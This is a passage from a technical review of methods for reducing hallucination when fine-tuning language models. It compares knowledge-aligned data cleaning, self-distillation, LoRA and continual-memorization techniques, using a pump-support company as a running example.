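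Becker and colleagues call a training example knowledge-aligned if the base model knows every claim that the answer adds to the prompt. In the reply "Uneven bolt loading makes the P-40 casing leak. Tighten the bolts in a cross pattern to 35 Nm," the base model probably knows everything except the number. An aligned version would keep the cross pattern and drop the 35 Nm.

Becker and colleagues compared four ways of producing such answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the oldest, and *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNIT. Becker and colleagues introduced the other two, Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite.

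| Method | Starting answer | A claim counts as known if |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model's own | The base model wrote it |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model's own | The base model wrote it and a source supports it |
| UNIT | The original | The model's uncertainty about it is below a cut-off |
| Recall Rewrite | The original | The model's answers to several questions agree with it |

### Using the model's own answers

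In the experiments that led to FLAME, Lin and colleagues let Llama-2 7B consult retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these biographies scored 35.7, while a copy fine-tuned on biographies the original model had written without documents scored 37.9. The more accurate training answers therefore produced a slightly less accurate model, though the gap is small for a test on 183 people. The gap was much larger when they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preferring the document-based biographies gave a score of 23.5, while preferring the more accurate of the model's own biographies gave 41.6.

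To apply FLAME, a developer has a model sort the prompts into those that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For each factual prompt, the developer shows the pretrained model five similar prompts from the training data with their human answers. The pretrained model can't yet follow instructions, but it can continue this pattern. The developer samples ten answers from it and uses them as training targets in place of the human answer. The other prompts keep their human answers.

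With Llama-2 70B, this raised the biography score from 44.7 to 49.5. Errors per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The pretrained model had scored 53.1 with worked examples in its prompt, so FLAME recovered a little over half of what standard SFT had lost. On a third set of factual prompts, the score barely changed (54.4 before, 54.2 after). These figures are for SFT alone; the full method adds a round of preference training.

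Becker and colleagues found no such gain with Qwen3-4B. FLAME scored 33.4 on biographies, against 34.1 for standard SFT, even though both teams took their prompts from Open Assistant. The most likely reason is model size. A 4B model writes more false claims than a 70B model, and FLAME trains on all of them. This explanation is untested, because the two studies also differ in model family and scoring tools, and neither ran the full method on a small and a large version of the same model.

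FLAME would be a poor choice for the pump company regardless of model size. When asked for the P-40 torque, the base model would invent a value, and the company would then train on that invented value.

Evidence Rewrite also checks the answers against Wikipedia. The base model writes an answer and then a longer, more detailed version. A second model splits the longer version into claims, a search finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a verifier keeps only the claims that the passages support. A rewriter turns these into a fluent answer, or into a refusal if too little is left. The longer version is useful because the check removes so many claims. Without the longer version, the trained model's biographies contained 2,453 supported claims instead of 3,663.

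The company could run the same check against its own manuals. The check would remove nearly all the invented torque values, but a lucky guess would pass. If the base model picks evenly among fifty values, about one guess in fifty will match the manual and stay in the data as if the model knew it.

### Dropping the claims the model is unsure of

UNIT starts from the original answer and measures how uncertain the base model is about each claim in it. To keep uncertainty about phrasing out of the score, Wu and colleagues use claim-conditioned probability. At each token x of a claim, they take the model's most probable alternatives. A language-inference model then sorts these into ones that keep the meaning (the set M), ones that contradict it, and ones that lead to a different kind of statement. With T for the first two groups together, the token's score and the claim's uncertainty are

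$$c(x) = \frac{\sum_{v \in M} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in T} P(v)}, \qquad U(\text{claim}) = 1 - \prod_{x} c(x)$$

Suppose that after "Tighten the bolts to" the model gives 10% to "35", 10% to "40", 5% to "45" and 40% to "the", as in "the value on the rating plate". The last option states no torque, so it is left out of the score. The three torques total 25%, so the score for "35" is 10/25, or 0.4. If every other token in the claim scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6.

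Wu and colleagues set the cut-off at the 75th percentile of uncertainty across the dataset. A language model then rewrites each answer using only the claims below the cut-off, or writes an apology if none remain. This rule always removes about a quarter of the claims. If the base model lacked half the facts in the pump replies, many torque values it didn't know would remain in the answers. If it lacked only 5%, the rule would delete a lot of sound engineering content. The company would have to choose its own cut-off by checking a sample.

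Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on various mixtures of human-written answers, including long answers from seven fields such as biomedicine and finance. UNIT improved truthfulness with every mixture. With all the specialist answers and no other data, it raised Llama's biography score from 50.15 to 70.54 and Qwen's from 49.55 to 54.40. UNIT also made Llama's answers less informative with every mixture, as judged by GPT-4o, which was told to ignore truth. The results for Qwen were mixed.

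The uncertainty score suits questions that ask for information, but it can fail on reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' example, a model must calculate a = 2 + 2 and then b = a + 1. If it answers a = 3 and then b = 4, the wrong value of b may look certain because it follows from the wrong value of a. Staff replies that calculate a pump's power consumption would need a different test.

A simpler option is to drop whole examples. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated how familiar each example was to the base model by sampling several answers to the prompt and measuring how consistent they were and how many matched the target in meaning. Choosing examples by familiarity alone hurt instruction following, so they added a quality score. Training on the top 5% of a 52,002-example dataset raised the biography score from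 42.4 to 50.3. But models trained on the same amount of data chosen by three existing quality filters scored between 47.9 and 48.2, so familiarity accounts for only about two of the eight points.

### Asking the model about each claim

Recall Rewrite tests the base model's knowledge more directly, by asking it questions. Becker and colleagues first use a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to split the original answer into claims and set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and simple reasoning. GPT-5 mini then writes five differently worded questions for each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice without any documents. GPT-5 mini labels each of the ten answers as agreeing with the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.

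Let e_j be the number of agreeing answers to question j, and d_j the number of contradicting ones. The claim counts as known if

$$\left|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\right| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\right| \le 2$$

A claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an agreeing answer and no more than two draw a contradiction. The first condition guards against a question that gives the answer away, and the second allows for vague questions with several right answers. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if it judges that too little is left.

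These claims come from their training data:

| Claim | Agree | Contradict | Unrelated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe | 0 | 10 | 0 | Removed |
| The Commonwealth's capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Kept |
| Warsaw became the Commonwealth's capital in 1596 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Removed |
| A large language model processes and generates human language | 2 | 0 | 8 | Removed |

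The dark-matter claim is true, but the base model answered 27% every time, roughly dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The method should remove the claim, because it tests claims against the model's knowledge rather than for truth.

The two Warsaw claims show that whether a claim is removed depends heavily on the questions asked about it. Nine of the ten answers about the removed claim gave the right year, so knowledge of Polish-Lithuanian history was not the problem. But the questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one. Of the 8,199 claims removed for Qwen3-4B, 1,575 had no contradicting answer, and the base model may have known many of these.

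The rewriter also introduces errors. It turned 302 of the 3,467 usable examples into refusals, and for 114 of those refusals the test had removed no more than a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge. One of them was a response to a request for Python code to generate Tribonacci numbers, where the only unknown claim was about how to number the sequence. The trained model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

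### What the four methods achieved

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the opening exchanges of 3,468 Open Assistant conversations, using the same settings for every method. They then asked each model for 500 biographies. The share in the fourth column covers only claims the model made.

| Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
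| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite's 42-point gain over standard SFT comes mostly from refusals, which this version of FActScore counts as fully supported. A fairer comparison uses the 248 people about whom both models wrote a biography. Standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per person, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from about 48.5% to 56.3%, a gain of around eight points.

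The refusals were still well placed. Standard SFT wrote biographies for 248 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused to write about, and in 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. One was of Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom standard SFT described as a Swedish singer. Only one of the 248, on the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly right. Recall Rewrite reduced the number of false claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, and refusals accounted for roughly 5,100 of the drop. Losing 2,500 true claims to avoid 7,000 false ones might be a good trade for bolt torques but not for a general help desk.

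The refusals were less accurate on a second test, WildHalu, which covers 500 people, products and other subjects. Recall Rewrite refused 55 prompts, including eight that standard SFT had answered mostly correctly. One of those eight was about Lovenox, a blood thinner, and all 21 of standard SFT's claims about it were correct.

The number of refusals in the training data also had a large effect. In a separate run, Becker and colleagues applied the same rule for known claims but kept only 100 of the 302 refusals. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims was 43.9% instead of 56.2%. UNIT's share was slightly higher, at 45.1%, and it produced far more supported claims (5,043 against 2,989). On biographies, Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT therefore seems to come more from its refusal examples than from its better test of knowledge. UNIT has the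 better case as a pure filter, since it made this model more accurate while losing almost no supported claims.

### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether unknown claims cause the errors. Becker and colleagues therefore built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that needed knowledge, all were known to the model in one set, half in another, and none in the third.

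| Known claims in the answers | Refusals, of 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

This is the best evidence that the content of the answers matters, because all three sets had the same number of refusals. It also suggests that partial cleaning achieves little. Going from no known claims to half barely changed accuracy, and nearly all the gain came from removing the remaining unknown claims.

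The imitation argument may explain this. The fully known set trains the model to refuse when it lacks the facts and answer when it has them. The other two sets also train it to answer some questions without the facts, so the refusals no longer follow a pattern it can learn. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that refusals attached to random questions don't teach a model when to refuse.

The test covers one model and one dataset. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown set, because the base model knew most of the claims in the original data, leaving fewer unknown ones to keep.

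### Comparison with later training stages

Most organisations start from a chat model whose developers have already put it through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Becker and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B, which has a public checkpoint after each stage, to compare this route with cleaner SFT data. They also trained their own versions from the same pretrained model:

| OLMo 3 7B | Refusals, of 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
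|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 34.7 |
| Official, after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 66.3 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 72.4 |
| Standard SFT on Open Assistant | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 35.2 |
| Recall Rewrite on Open Assistant | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 56.6 |

The later stages taught the official model to refuse without reducing the number of supported claims, which Recall Rewrite did not do. On WildHalu, 82.7% of Recall Rewrite's claims were supported, a higher share than for any official checkpoint (78.5% after reinforcement learning). The official models were trained on different and probably much larger datasets, so we can't tell from these figures which approach is better.

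They also seem to conflict with the Tülu 3 checkpoints, where confident wrong answers increased over the same training stages. The Tülu test used short factual questions and counted only answers with high token probability, while this one used biographies and rewarded refusals. The developers also used different training data and rewards. The effect of later training on hallucination probably depends on these choices, and a company can't infer it from the names of the stages.

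Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen3-4B also did better than Recall Rewrite on biographies. It refused about as often (243 times) but made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many. If a company starts from such a model, its first concern should be preserving the developer's improvements. Becker and colleagues started from pretrained models and did not test whether cleaned data helps preserve them.

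### Data that is clean for only one model

Qwen3-4B and OLMo have learned different facts, so a dataset cleaned for Qwen may still train OLMo to state facts it lacks. Becker and colleagues tested both models on the same 39,853 claims. Qwen failed on 8,199 and OLMo on 7,685, though not necessarily on the same ones. Becker and colleagues released a separate training set for each model.

Wee and Baghdadi's 7B model gave about twice as many wrong answers with a 13B model's labels as with its own. Wu and colleagues found that adding more specialist answers made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful under standard SFT but had no such effect on Qwen2.5-14B. Removing uncertain claims also helped Llama much more than Qwen. They suggest that more of the data is unfamiliar to weaker models.

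Whether a claim counts as known depends on the rule used to classify it as well as on the model. When Becker and colleagues made the rule stricter or looser, the share of claims that counted as known for Qwen3-4B ranged from 53.6% to 84.7%. Stricter rules generally produced models that were more accurate but said less. A loose rule may keep some useful examples, since Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from training on facts that the model recalled only some of the time.

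The pump company would therefore have to clean its data again whenever it changed its base model, and also before a second round of fine-tuning, because the first round changes what the model knows. The cost is manageable. Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees for the 3,468 conversations, so 10,000 replies of similar length would cost about $130. Becker and colleagues consider the procedure too expensive in its present form for the much larger datasets that developers use to build chat models.

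### Losing the facts the company wanted to teach

The base model already has most of the facts in general conversation data, so the method removes only minor details. Among the answers that Recall Rewrite didn't turn into refusals, the median answer kept 97% of its characters. But most of the pump replies depend on facts the base model lacks. The method would remove the P-40 torque, the seal kits and the meaning of E17, which are the reasons the company wanted its own model.

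If a customer asked only for the torque, removing it would leave no answer, so the rewriter would substitute a refusal. This could turn thousands of the company's replies into refusals. Tripling the number of refusals in the Open Assistant data nearly quadrupled refusals on biographies. A training set of mostly refusals would probably make the model refuse questions about cavitation too. The company would have to limit the number of refusals, which makes this a form of deliberate refusal training.

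A model trained on the cleaned data would write like the support staff, explain general engineering and invent fewer specifications, but it could not give the P-40 torque. Becker and colleagues accept this because they regard SFT as a poor way to add knowledge and recommend retrieval or continued pretraining instead. Their remedy suits a company that fine-tunes for tone, format or procedure and whose data contains unfamiliar facts only by accident.

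As a compromise, the company could keep the facts it needs, such as the torques, and delete only incidental details, such as the name of a customer's plant. This may not reduce fabrication by much. In Becker and colleagues' controlled test, training answers in which half the claims that needed knowledge were unknown to the model did almost as badly as answers in which all of them were. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) instead keeps risky claims in the data but adds a penalty when the model becomes too confident in them.

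## Changing how training updates the model

The pump company can instead leave the unfamiliar facts in the replies and change how training updates the weights. Some methods protect facts the model already knows, while others help it learn new facts or keep them through later training.

### Training only part of the network

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment with known and unknown facts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but froze some of the weights. When they trained only the attention layers, accuracy on old facts outside the training data ended at 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after standard SFT. But the model learned only 1.0% of the new facts, while with standard SFT it learned 94.6%. Training only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as training everything.

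Training only the attention layers seems to protect old facts only because it teaches the model so few new ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only some of the matrices in the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and kept 88.3% accuracy on the old ones, which is between the two extremes. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and the old facts were protected only when they trained a single matrix in each attention layer. A company would therefore have to test which weights to freeze in its own model.

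Early stopping would have protected old facts about as well, since standard SFT also peaked at 93%, but freezing removes the need to choose when to stop training.

Freezing part of the model suits a company that wants it to learn only the tone and format of its staff's replies, but it may not reduce fabrication. The training replies still contain torques, and a model that can't memorise which torque belongs to which pump can lower its loss only by guessing, as in the example with ten pressure limits. Kaplan and colleagues tested old facts, so their results don't show whether a partly frozen model invents more answers about unfamiliar subjects.

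### Self-distillation

To teach new facts while keeping old ones, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts alone, so that it learned the question format. They then saved a frozen copy and continued training on the full mixture, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_t^{(\tau)} \,\|\, q_t^{(\tau)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

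Here p_t is the frozen copy's distribution over the next token at position t, and q_t is the distribution of the model in training. The KL divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a temperature τ below 1 makes both distributions sharper. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, whereas standard SFT lost about 15 points. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts, only 1.2 points fewer than with standard SFT. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on old facts settled at about 95%, compared with 85 to 86% after standard SFT. The benefit was larger for maybe-known facts, where accuracy in these two models stayed at 62 to 65% with self-distillation but fell to between 45 and 49% with standard SFT. Self-distillation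 didn't help with weakly known facts in the 1.5B model.

It may seem odd that a model can learn a torque while paying a penalty for disagreeing with a copy that doesn't know it. Suppose the copy gives each of fifty torques a 2% chance, and the correct one is 35. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the combined loss on that token is lowest at

$$q(35) = \frac{1 + \lambda\,p(35)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{1 + 0.02}{2} = 0.51$$

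The other 49 values keep about 1% each. With τ = 0.5, the probability of the correct torque is nearly the same, at about 52%. The correct torque is far more probable than any other value, so a system that always takes the most probable token will output 35. A system that samples tokens according to their probabilities would give a wrong torque almost half the time. A real network shares weights between tokens and won't reach exactly these probabilities, but the calculation suggests that a company using self-distillation should turn off random sampling for specifications and recheck any confidence threshold.

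The results depend on when the frozen copy is saved and how strong the penalty is. When Kaplan and colleagues used the base model as the copy, before it had learned the question format, the model learned new facts more slowly and did worst on old ones. Copies saved after more than one pass on the data protected old facts less well. A stronger penalty (λ = 1.5) reduced forgetting, but the model needed many more passes to learn the new facts.

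### Why limiting weight changes did less

A simpler idea is to stop the weights from moving far. An L2 penalty adds the squared distance between the current weights and an earlier snapshot to the loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each weight's squared movement by an estimate of how much old tasks depend on that weight. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues compared the best version of each with self-distillation:

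| Training | Accuracy on old facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty towards a snapshot | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A much stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

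Kaplan and colleagues explain this with their associative memory model. An L2 penalty limits the size of a change to the memory, but the damage to what it stores about Milan depends on the change's direction. Learning about Bergadena requires a change that also affects what is stored about Milan, so a penalty strong enough to protect the old knowledge also blocks the new fact. Self-distillation instead limits how much probability shifts between competing answers, and these shifts are how interference causes errors.

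A further test supports this explanation. When the penalty covered only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, the model lost about 3 points on old facts, as it did with the full penalty. When the penalty covered 76 random tokens instead, the model lost about 10 points, as it did with standard SFT.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to EWC, which needs data from the old task to estimate which weights matter. For a language model, that is the pretraining data, but Kaplan and colleagues had to use a sample of known facts from the training set instead.

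LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap and very common way to fine-tune. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank r of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts how training can change the matrix, but the model in the table still learned 94.8% of the new facts, and learning them disturbed its knowledge of the old ones in much the same way.

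LoRA has a better record at protecting general abilities. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on programming instructions. On common-sense and science questions, the model scored 0.509 after LoRA with rank 64 and 0.414 after full fine-tuning. The model also learned less with LoRA, scoring 0.417 on coding after four passes, against 0.497 for the best full fine-tuning run. When the training data was mathematics, LoRA with rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning.

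Researchers disagree about whether LoRA itself reduces forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, though not in every case. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons used a single learning rate for each method. With a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less, and some of its checkpoints learned more and forgot less than LoRA. A company that already uses LoRA to save memory has no reason to stop, but shouldn't count on it to preserve facts.

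### Results on ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies in their Alpaca experiment. After five passes, accuracy on known facts was 79.5% with standard SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation (13 more correct answers out of 229), and 86.0% with attention-only training (15 more than standard SFT).

A larger model judged the quality of the answers by comparing them with reference answers on 200 instructions. It chose the fine-tuned model's answers 50.5% of the time after standard SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. Repeated tests of the same base model varied by about two points, so the first two are effectively tied.

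On this dataset, early stopping would have protected old facts about as well as either remedy, since peak accuracy with standard SFT was slightly higher than the final accuracy with either one. Self-distillation is more useful when the company needs to keep training until the model has learned the torque values, as in the controlled experiment.

None of the models tested had more than 8 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show whether a much larger model would need the protection less.

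### Learning from a copy that has the answer

A frozen copy of the model can also teach the new facts if its prompt contains the answer. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and an example answer, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in that response. This is "on-policy" training, because the model learns from text it wrote itself.

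For the P-40, the teacher would have the engineer's reply in its prompt and would assign a high probability to 35 Nm. It would state the number in the model's usual wording, so the student would learn the number without also copying the engineer's style.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using Wikipedia articles about 2025 natural disasters that were not in the model's training data. The articles totaled about 200,000 tokens, and the questions and answers generated from them totaled about 1 million. "Strict" accuracy requires every detail to be right. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depend on the new facts without mentioning them.

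| Method | Strict accuracy | Accuracy on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on the questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt, no training | 91% | 100% |

These are very good results for facts stored in the weights, but the method took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model uses an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3B model scored lower with this method than with SFT, while a 7B model scored four points higher and a 14B model seven points higher.

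Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting after training on skills such as tool use, where their method preserved general abilities better than SFT did. That doesn't establish that it preserves individual facts while teaching new ones. *MixSD* (2026) gives reason for doubt. It taught three Qwen3 models facts about an invented world, then tested them on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Each cell gives the share of new facts recalled, then the average score on the general tests:

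| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 56.5 | 0%, 82.6 | 0%, 72.2 |
| Standard SFT | 99%, 14.3 | 100%, 43.2 | 100%, 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99%, 5.1 | 100%, 60.6 | 99%, 61.8 |
| MixSD, half the tokens from each source | 97%, 40.3 | 89%, 77.5 | 97%, 72.4 |

On-policy self-distillation had a higher average score than SFT in the two larger models. But on MMLU, the test closest to factual knowledge, it did worse than SFT at all three sizes. The 8B model, for example, scored 73.1% before training, 67.4% after SFT and 53.6% after self-distillation.

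*MixSD* proposes a simpler procedure. The base model writes a new training target one token at a time. For each token, a weighted coin toss determines whether the model's prompt includes the correct answer. Ordinary SFT on these targets changes the model less because the model already gives most of the tokens a high probability. However, if the model writes the fact being taught, such as a torque value, without the answer in its prompt, the target contains a guess. This may be why recall fell to 71–85% when 70% of the tokens came from the prompt without the answer.

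### Penalising confidence in risky facts

PRISM, the confidence penalty of Xu and colleagues, requires a risk score between 0 and 1 for each sentence in the training answers, and a sentence inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it relies on. The extra loss on a factual token is

$$\lambda\,\alpha_t\,\bigl(-\log(1-p_t)\bigr)$$

where p_t is the model's probability for the target token and α_t is the risk score. The penalty is 0.69 times λα_t when p_t is 0.5, and 4.6 times λα_t when p_t is 0.99. It applies only if the target is already the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was multiplied by one minus the risk. A sentence with the maximum risk of 1 can never meet that condition, so the method leaves the riskiest sentences unpenalised.

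Average scores on three factual tests rose only slightly, from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing λ moved the 4B model's average between 73.7 and 74.5 without a clear pattern, so its half-point gain may be noise.

More importantly, two of these tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and the third measured whether the output was consistent with a given text. Xu and colleagues have therefore shown some improvement in how models use documents, but the pump company can't tell from these results whether PRISM would reduce invented torque values when the model answers from memory.

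### How much text a new fact needs

A model can memorise a short answer from very little text. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used a rank-1 LoRA adapter to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 3,000 facts it didn't know. After ten passes over one question per fact, the model recalled 98% of the 3,000 facts. With ten paraphrases of each question, it learned faster and recalled 99%. But they tested the model on the original questions, so these results don't measure whether paraphrases helped it answer reworded questions, which is their main purpose.

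With 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts for each new one reduced the share of test questions on which the model became less reliable from 23.5% to 14.9%. However, the model had learned only 48% of the new facts after ten passes, so some of the protection probably came from learning less.

A model needs more text to learn a fact well enough to use it in different ways. The base model learned most of its facts from raw text, but continued pretraining on a company's manuals is unlikely to work as well, because each manual states a torque only once or twice. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found plain continued pretraining on a small collection of documents ineffective. It recommends generating a much larger synthetic collection from the documents and training on that instead.

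*AFCS* (2026) describes one way to write the extra text, EntiGraph, which extracts the entities in a collection and writes new passages about pairs and triples of them. For the pump company, one passage might compare the P-40 with the P-55, and another might connect the P-40, its seal kit and error code E17. Other methods turn each extracted fact into questions and answers or instructions. The company would have to check the generated passages, because any torque value the writing model gets wrong would become training data.

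These studies don't establish a fixed number of tokens per fact. Shenfeld and colleagues' fivefold expansion would turn a 200,000-token set of manuals into a million tokens of questions and answers. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on about 200 billion synthetic tokens derived from 52,183 Wikipedia articles, or roughly 3.8 million tokens per article. That data also had to teach the model language and reasoning, so a company adapting an existing model should need far less. It could start with ten wordings per fact and add more until the model reliably answers reworded and indirect questions.

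### Training on half-known facts in stages

Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from maybe-known facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a two-stage procedure on this finding. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on maybe-known facts until test accuracy stopped rising, then reclassified all the training facts. In the second stage, they trained on the facts that were now maybe known, including some that had started as weakly known or unknown. They added 20% of the highly known facts to limit forgetting.

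Test accuracy rose from 29.93% to 32.98% after the first stage and to 33.80% after the second. For Llama 3 8B, the second stage added 0.43 points. Further rounds with Qwen2 did not improve accuracy.

The abstract reports a 24% increase in the knowledge acquired, which compares the gain after two stages with the gain after one. The number of highly known training facts had risen by 15,533 after one stage and by a total of 19,265 after two. The total number of highly known facts was only 7.5% higher after two stages than after one.

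Staged training does little to teach a model facts it lacks. Accuracy on test questions that were unknown at the start was 1.62% after one stage and 2.15% after two. During the first stage, 10,439 weakly known or unknown training facts moved into a higher category, but 5,285 also moved up when Li and colleagues retested the untrained model. The procedure could make the pump model more reliable on general engineering, but it won't teach the model the P-40 torque.

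### Keeping the new facts through the next update

When the pump company launches new products and fine-tunes again, the model can lose what it learned in the first round. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B to 100% accuracy on 2,000 unfamiliar facts and then trained it on other data. When the first set came from TriviaQA and the second also consisted of facts, accuracy on the first set fell to 39.8% on average. After training on one dataset, it fell to 4.3%. Replaying a tenth of the first set during the second round didn't bring accuracy above 60%.

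Mixing in unrelated text worked better. Their method, REMIX, adds random word sequences to the first round and general text to the second, with two added examples for every fact. The table shows how much of the first set the model retained after a second round on facts:

| First set of facts | Nothing added | General text in the second round only | Random words first, then general text |
|---|---|---|---|
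| Random codes | 13.5% | 27.8% | 53.2% |
| PopQA, about obscure subjects | 47.0% | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

For natural questions, all of the benefit came from the general text. The random words helped with arbitrary codes, which resemble seal-kit numbers. Adding general text to the first round instead of a later one reduced retention of the TriviaQA facts to 8.8%. The benefit also depends on the model. With Mistral-7B, retention of TriviaQA was 83.2% with nothing added, and REMIX lowered it slightly to 80.5%.

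Chen and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, the same kind of term that worked for Kaplan's team, but it barely helped. The choice of reference model may explain the difference. They compared the model in training with "the original reference model", and if that was the model before the first round, it didn't contain the facts they wanted to keep. A company using self-distillation for its second update should therefore freeze a copy of the model that already contains the P-40 torque and use that as the reference.

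Even when a model retains a fact through later training, it may struggle to use it. After memorising random codes, the model was given two keys and asked for the value of the first. When the second round of training had consisted of facts, it answered correctly at most 11.2% of the time, even with REMIX. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on pump data may be able to state the torques of the P-40 and P-55 but still fail when a customer asks which is higher.

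### A pump that appears in no document

These methods help the model keep old facts or learn the ones in the training data. They don't teach it facts the data leaves out. *It's All Training* gives the example of a model trained on articles about elephants, which doesn't learn about giraffes. The methods also don't teach the model to abstain when a customer asks about a pump that no document mentions.

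Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to abstain. Pletenev and colleagues used a model that refused 3,189 of their 21,036 questions (15%) before training. After they taught it one new fact, it refused 758, and after ten facts it refused none. Of the 3,189 questions it had first refused, it now answered only about 23 correctly every time. The model trained on ten facts also gave the French town of Alençon as its answer 9,393 times. Their learning rate was high, and a lower one might have preserved more refusals, but none of their training targets was a refusal.

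On-policy self-distillation may add to this problem. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the method produced more confident responses with fewer expressions of uncertainty, especially when the teacher's prompt contained more information. This follows from the imitation argument, because a teacher that has the answer will tend to hedge less, and the student learns to imitate it.

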